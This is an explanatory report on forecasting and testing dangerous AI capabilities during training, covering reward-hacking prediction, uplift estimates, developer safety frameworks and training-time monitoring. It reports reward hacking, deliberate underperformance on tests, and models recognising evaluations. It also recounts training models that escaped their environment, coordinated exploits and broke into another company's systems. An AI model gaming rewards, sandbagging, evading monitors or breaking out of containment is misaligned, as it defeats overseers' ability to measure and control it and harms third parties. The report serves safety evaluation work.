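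Filtering training data doesn't remove a capability in every setting. Models trained on filtered data still answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could therefore find the missing information, and a developer who tested it without the tool would wrongly treat the run as one where the capability never developed. Filtering also doesn't provide an obvious control for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular fact.

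### Predicting reward hacking

Researchers have more data on one unwanted behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) looked for early signs of it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model trained on people's preferences grades the answers. The experiments used 64 prompts and models about the size of GPT-2.

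The study compares a model's answers to the same prompt at two successive checkpoints. It counts the change as reward hacking if the reward model's score rises while the score from a separate judge, a Claude model, falls. This happened in 127 of 1,920 comparisons (6.6%). In three of 12 training settings, the average scores showed no reward hacking, but the scores on some individual prompts did. An aggregate benchmark can hide a change in one skill in the same way.

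Abahana then tried to predict these cases using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint, including its scores, the length and repetitiveness of its answers, and how far it had moved from the model before RL. The prediction had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. This means that a randomly chosen case of reward hacking had about an 82% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless case.

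A ROC-AUC of 0.82 would be less useful in practice than it sounds, because only about 38 of the roughly 576 comparisons in the test set were reward hacking.

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking followed | 30 | 8 |
| No reward hacking | 150 | 388 |

The warning caught 79% of cases, but only one warning in six was correct. This may be good enough for choosing which answers a person should check, as Abahana suggests, but it isn't good enough for deciding whether to stop a run.

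The test was also easier than a real forecast. Abahana divided the comparisons at random, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the training and test data. More than half of the prompts had repeated cases of reward hacking, and the predictor may have learned to recognise them. Its strongest single signal was a high score from the judge at the earlier checkpoint. A high score has more room to fall, and if it was high partly by luck, it would tend to fall at the later checkpoint regardless of what the model had learned.

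A forecast for a whole run would be more useful. *SimHack* (2026) predicts when reward hacking will begin under a given RL set-up, before the run starts. Its data come from 325 RL runs on programming problems, which covered 33 set-ups and took about 9,000 GPU hours. The median error was 11.3%, or about 23 steps if hacking began at step 200. The predicted order of the set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order, and the method also worked for unseen model sizes and learning rates.

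How often a model hacked at the start was not enough to predict when hacking would take over, because the timing also depended on the training set-up and on chance. For example, hacking began sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, and presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse. A developer therefore can't judge the risk from the starting checkpoint alone, and would need a new forecast after changing the RL plan.

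EleutherAI tried to predict which kinds of cheating would appear. Its researchers started the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely, then corrected for how rarely the model would write that text itself. Early in training, the resulting estimates were too low by factors of ten or more, but the trend in these estimates perfectly separated the exploits that later emerged from those that didn't. The researchers caution that this prediction task may be unrealistic and that the method still needs testing in actual RL runs.

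### From benchmark scores to human uplift

Even an accurate test of a model doesn't show how much harm a person could do with it. Uplift studies measure this by giving people a task with and without a model's help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as

U = performance with the model / performance without it.

If people score 20 points on a task unaided and 50 with a model, U is 2.5. Such studies can take months, far too long to repeat at every checkpoint. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose estimating uplift from benchmark scores:

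U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where B₁, B₂ and so on are the model's benchmark scores, and each β is a weight that researchers would fit to past uplift studies. They suggest different benchmarks for different dangers, such as biology exams for biological risk and exploit-writing tests for hacking. A developer would run a new human study only as a spot check or when the estimate crossed a threshold.

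They haven't fitted this equation, and doing so would be difficult with the public studies they list. Only five of the nine experiments in the list give a value for U. Those five provide nine values between 0.94 and 2.5, all for tasks related to biological threats. Fitting an equation with five benchmarks would require estimating five weights from these nine values. The list includes one experiment on hacking, which gives no value for U.

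The tasks also differ too much to combine. Claude Opus 4 had an uplift of 2.5 in one experiment and 1.82 in another. Its benchmark scores were presumably the same for both, so no weighting of those scores could explain the difference. Researchers would need to test many models on the same task, with enough participants to measure U precisely. Some existing experiments had only eight or ten people per group.

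A weighted sum works worst in the most worrying cases. If people can't do a task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but the equation can't produce an infinite value from any finite set of scores. Even with good data, the equation would only estimate the uplift from an existing checkpoint. For advance notice, a developer would also have to forecast the benchmark scores and assume that the relationship between scores and uplift still held for a model more capable than any in the human studies.

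## What frontier developers test during training

The developers of the most capable models hold checkpoints that outsiders never see. Several have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond if they find them. Early frameworks tied these tests to the amount of training, but current ones mostly tie them to a model's release or its use inside the company. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves whether and when to test unfinished models.

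### Testing by amount of compute

Early rules for when to test were based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. A run with twice the compute and a method twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2023 framework, describes a rule that required testing at least every time effective compute doubled, using versions of the model fine-tuned for the dangerous capability. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from a research group that evaluates AI models, sets the testing interval at a fourfold increase or six months, whichever comes first.

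Rules like these leave long gaps between tests late in a run. Suppose a model trains at a steady pace for 45 days, roughly as Olmo 3's larger model did, and its developer tests it on the last day.

| Compute increase between tests | Day of the previous test | Days without a test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 times | 11 | 34 |
| 6 times | 7.5 | 37.5 |

Under the two wider schedules, nobody would test the model during the last month, when it is most capable. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* also objects to wide spacing between tests. It points out that the ability to learn from context emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so another change could alter a model's risks over a threefold increase or less. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the sharpest part of this ability's emergence took only a doubling of training tokens.

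### What the current frameworks promise

The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework*. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers the same topics. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

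| Framework | What triggers a test or review | Models still in training | Margin below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of a significantly more capable model, or internal use of a significantly riskier one | Covered once in internal use | No figure |
| OpenAI | Deployment | Assessment possible but not promised | No figure, but a threshold counts as crossed if OpenAI can't rule it out |
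| Google DeepMind | First outside deployment, or a meaningful jump in capability | Early-warning tests | An alert threshold below the critical level |
| EU Code of Practice | Points the developer chooses, such as an amount of compute or time | Lighter tests throughout the model's life | Required, but the developer sets its size |

Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. When it decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. None of these triggers is an amount of compute or a test score. Anthropic may well test checkpoints more often, but its rules on risk reports don't require it to. It says it can't yet specify which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

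A forecast can be enough to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the previous rate and automation is a plausible cause. However, the consequences of crossing a threshold are looser than they used to be. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

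OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level needs them during development. To comply, OpenAI has to know before training ends that a model is becoming Critical. But it sets no schedule for early testing. It promises its full set of tests only before deployment, and says risk assessment may take place during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 version for not discussing the details of the tests.

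Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 2.0 of its framework, it said it would assess models before and during training where appropriate. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks* describes the third version's frequent early-warning tests after pretraining or post-training. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* says the aim is to detect these levels throughout a model's life. That could include testing intermediate checkpoints, but it is much less specific than the sixfold rule of 2024.

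The EU Code comes closest to requiring tests of unfinished models, although a developer can choose widely spaced trigger points. The risk assessment sections of OpenAI's public summary under the Code don't list any trigger points. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if post-training changes what a model can do.

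### How much warning a margin gives

How much time an alert threshold gives a developer to prepare depends on how fast test scores rise during training. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 80% on a test and the alert is set at 50%. If the score rises by three points a week, the developer has ten weeks to prepare after the alert. If it jumps from 40% to 85% between two tests, the model has already passed the critical level when the developer gets the alert.

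Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, a margin meant to ensure that a model that passed the safety tests should stay below the threshold even with six times the effective compute. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in 2024 because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but it warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary. The fine-tuning forecasts of Snell and colleagues would also have fallen short of the buffer, since they reached between 1.9 and 4.3 times the compute.

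In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to show that a model fell below one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it had committed when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 that February, even though it had concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold.

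OpenAI's caution about thresholds it can't rule out protects against underestimating the current model, but it gives no advance warning of what the next checkpoint will do. OpenAI's 2025 framework also dropped the Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that these levels had helped people place models on a scale, even though they triggered no response. By contrast, in April 2026 Google DeepMind updated its account of its own framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) to introduce Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes these levels but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

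### Cheap tests that lead to fuller ones

Large developers train many models and can't test them all thoroughly. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how the forum's members choose which ones to test. Some set a minimum amount of compute, below which they don't run dangerous-capability tests unless the model is specialised, for example in biological sequences. For models above the minimum, they consider whether the model is a planned flagship, whether its design includes a major efficiency improvement, and which kinds of input it can handle.

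During the chosen runs, developers can track leading indicators, quick measurements that show when a model is pulling ahead of its predecessors, such as benchmark scores and perplexity on scientific or technical text. If the results differ greatly from the pattern of earlier models, developers run fuller tests. If those confirm the concern, the developer can tighten security for the rest of training or restrict who may use the model. An unexpectedly low score also deserves attention, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

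Some developers have begun building dashboards that display these indicators in real time, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that this isn't yet established practice. Others are experimenting with partial credit and with splitting difficult tasks into component skills. According to the report, nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a benchmark will translate into real-world capability, and it is difficult to extrapolate a model's final capabilities from early snapshots.

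Perplexity on text from one field is more useful for tracking skills than perplexity on everything a model reads, because an overall average can hide a new skill. This matters because, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI will publish how its perplexity scores have changed over time and wants developers to use perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a shared safety threshold. Cheng and colleagues' logic-trained model shows why the other tests are necessary, since it did better on 17 tasks than a model with the same perplexity.

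METR's template turns the idea of cheap early tests into a procedure. A developer can rely on low-cost benchmarks as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a set level on general tests such as MMLU.
- It scores well below human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on simple tests related to dangerous capabilities.
- It has no special training on chemical or biological data.

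Once any condition fails, the developer begins the fuller process. It looks for tasks that seem necessary for the dangerous capability, then tries hard to make the model succeed at them, including by fine-tuning it and giving it tools. If the model still fails, that is evidence that it lacks the capability. Before a larger run, the developer also fits scaling laws to the results and uses them to argue that the next model will stay below the threshold. An outside organisation must approve that argument, and the developer may train only as far as the approved argument allows.

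The template leaves the threshold scores blank but gives some scores for reference. On a set of questions about laboratory protocols, GPT-4o scored 57.4%, o1-preview 73.1% and human experts 79%. The leading developers' models passed these levels long ago, so the lightweight tests would always trigger the full process for them. These developers would need harder tests to tell one checkpoint from the next.

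### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest public case of a capability test changing a developer's plans before release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, no higher than High. It based the new judgement on tests from the previous few days and on expert opinion, and announced it the day after reaching it.

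OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reported that the company had also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run remained on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI made these decisions in response to both Astra's results and an earlier security incident.

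After further testing, OpenAI concluded on September 1 in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because the answers to public tests can leak into training data, OpenAI also built a private test from recently disclosed flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the model's release to September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking features to a group of testers.

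The tests gave OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards before release, but they detected a capability that Astra might already have had rather than forecasting one. Neither August announcement gives scores from successive checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell when the skill appeared or how long it went unnoticed. The perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't help, since the test can't show progress beyond that. OpenAI attributes the change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" to additional evidence, so the change doesn't show that Astra learned anything in between.

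A fuller record would report results from the same tests at several dated checkpoints, along with the decision that followed each result. Apollo Research's comparison of Claude Opus 4 checkpoints does part of this, but it measured scheming and covered only two checkpoints. Developers do have the checkpoints needed for such a record. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots from different stages of training over several months, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

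### Watching behaviour during training

After August, OpenAI relied heavily on monitoring, which looks for dangerous actions instead of measuring skills. In the system OpenAI describes, small classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6-Sol undergoes RL training or evaluation that involves tools.

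This is a large-scale use of internal measurements during training, but it serves a different purpose from the precursors researchers have studied. A classifier that recognises attempted break-ins responds when the model tries one, but it may not respond while the model is still learning the necessary skills.

A 2026 incident shows that behaviour in training can still give a warning. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a timeline of the preceding events. Weeks earlier, models in training had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI noticed only because this caused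 an outage. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in.

OpenAI therefore saw a sign of both the skill and the tendency weeks in advance, but treated it as a fault to repair. Its monitoring at the time didn't cover every training run that used tools. The case is easy to interpret in hindsight, though. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar episodes of cheating led to nothing, so the false-alarm rate of such a warning is unknown.

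OpenAI has since proposed rules that would make an episode like this harder to overlook. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier RL training. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team would write a dissenting report, that each senior reviewer could veto the run, and that training would pause automatically if staff didn't respond to a serious alert in time. Developers would have to do more to justify continuing a run, but the guidelines still depend on someone recognising the warning.

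### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but its practical gain in finding them was unclear, a difference that a single hacking score would have averaged out.

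A forecast based on the trend from earlier models would have put this level of exploitation in about November. It would have been off by more than six months, the testing interval Anthropic adopted in 2024, so it would have been a poor guide to when the safeguards had to be ready.

Measurements taken during Mythos Preview's training might have given better warning of the jump, but it hasn't been established that any did. Epoch AI's comparison with the trend can't show whether they did, because it covers the model Anthropic had already built. Anthropic's log of policy changes has three entries for April and May 2026, and none mentions a warning from training, though a policy log is an unlikely place to report one. Without dated scores from the run's checkpoints, we can't tell whether early warning worked or failed in this case. Mythos Preview does show that a jump large enough to change a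 release plan can depart from the trend by more than half a year.

### Reasons for testing late, and for testing more often

Full tests are slow. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, while tests for the specific skills whose absence would stop a person from causing serious harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Studies in which human participants simulate an attack need even more resources. In a 45-day pretraining run, the results of a two-week test would describe a checkpoint that was two weeks old, unless the developer paused training. Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days, so a two-week test wouldn't finish before post-training ended.

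Unfinished models are also hard to test well. A benchmark may reveal little about a model that hasn't yet been fine-tuned to answer questions, and the fine-tuning takes time to get right. Anthropic's policy originally called for tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late because its teams were improving how they drew out the model's abilities, and some tests still lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

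Developers can test for some dangers shortly before release. A model can help an unskilled criminal, for example, only after the criminal has access to it. As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, this reasoning fails for models that might act on their own, deceive their testers or attract state-backed thieves. Those dangers begin while the model is still inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, partly reflects this by placing containment at the research stage and alignment tests at internal deployment.

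*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) recommends that a developer with a new method first train a model with far less compute than the current best model uses, and compare the two models' abilities, because better algorithms and data have less predictable effects than extra compute. As the run approaches the level of the previous best model, automatic tests should become steadily more frequent, and training should stop if they find a sudden jump. This would close the long gap at the end of a run that results from testing only at fixed multiples of compute. More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. Hillebrandt suggests correcting for this statistically, but that makes small real jumps harder to detect.

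OpenAI wants to test more often, using automated tests that it can repeat whenever a model changes, because models now sometimes improve without a major new training run. The two positions are compatible if developers run quick tests continuously and save full ones for unusual results. This works only if the quick tests measure the right skill, and Apollo Research's comparison of precursor tests with scheming tests shows that they may not.

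### Models that suspect a test

Any schedule becomes less useful if models behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. To find out whether this suspicion changes a model's behaviour, a tester would need to compare cases with and without it, but at that rate 100 trials would provide only about four without it.

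Suspicion affects measurements of tendency more than measurements of capability, because a model that suspects it is being tested can easily behave well but can hide a skill only by deliberately failing. If suspicion grows during training, the scores alone can't show whether a falling rate of bad behaviour means that the model has improved or that it has learned to recognise tests. A high rate of suspicion in one pre-release version doesn't show when the suspicion developed, but developers could find out by recording it at every checkpoint alongside the test results.

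Frontier developers have started to account for models recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard on misalignment, because models may become better able to detect and manipulate tests. OpenAI's September guidelines include tracking whether a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour. A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so developers would also have to check its activations for signs that it suspects one.
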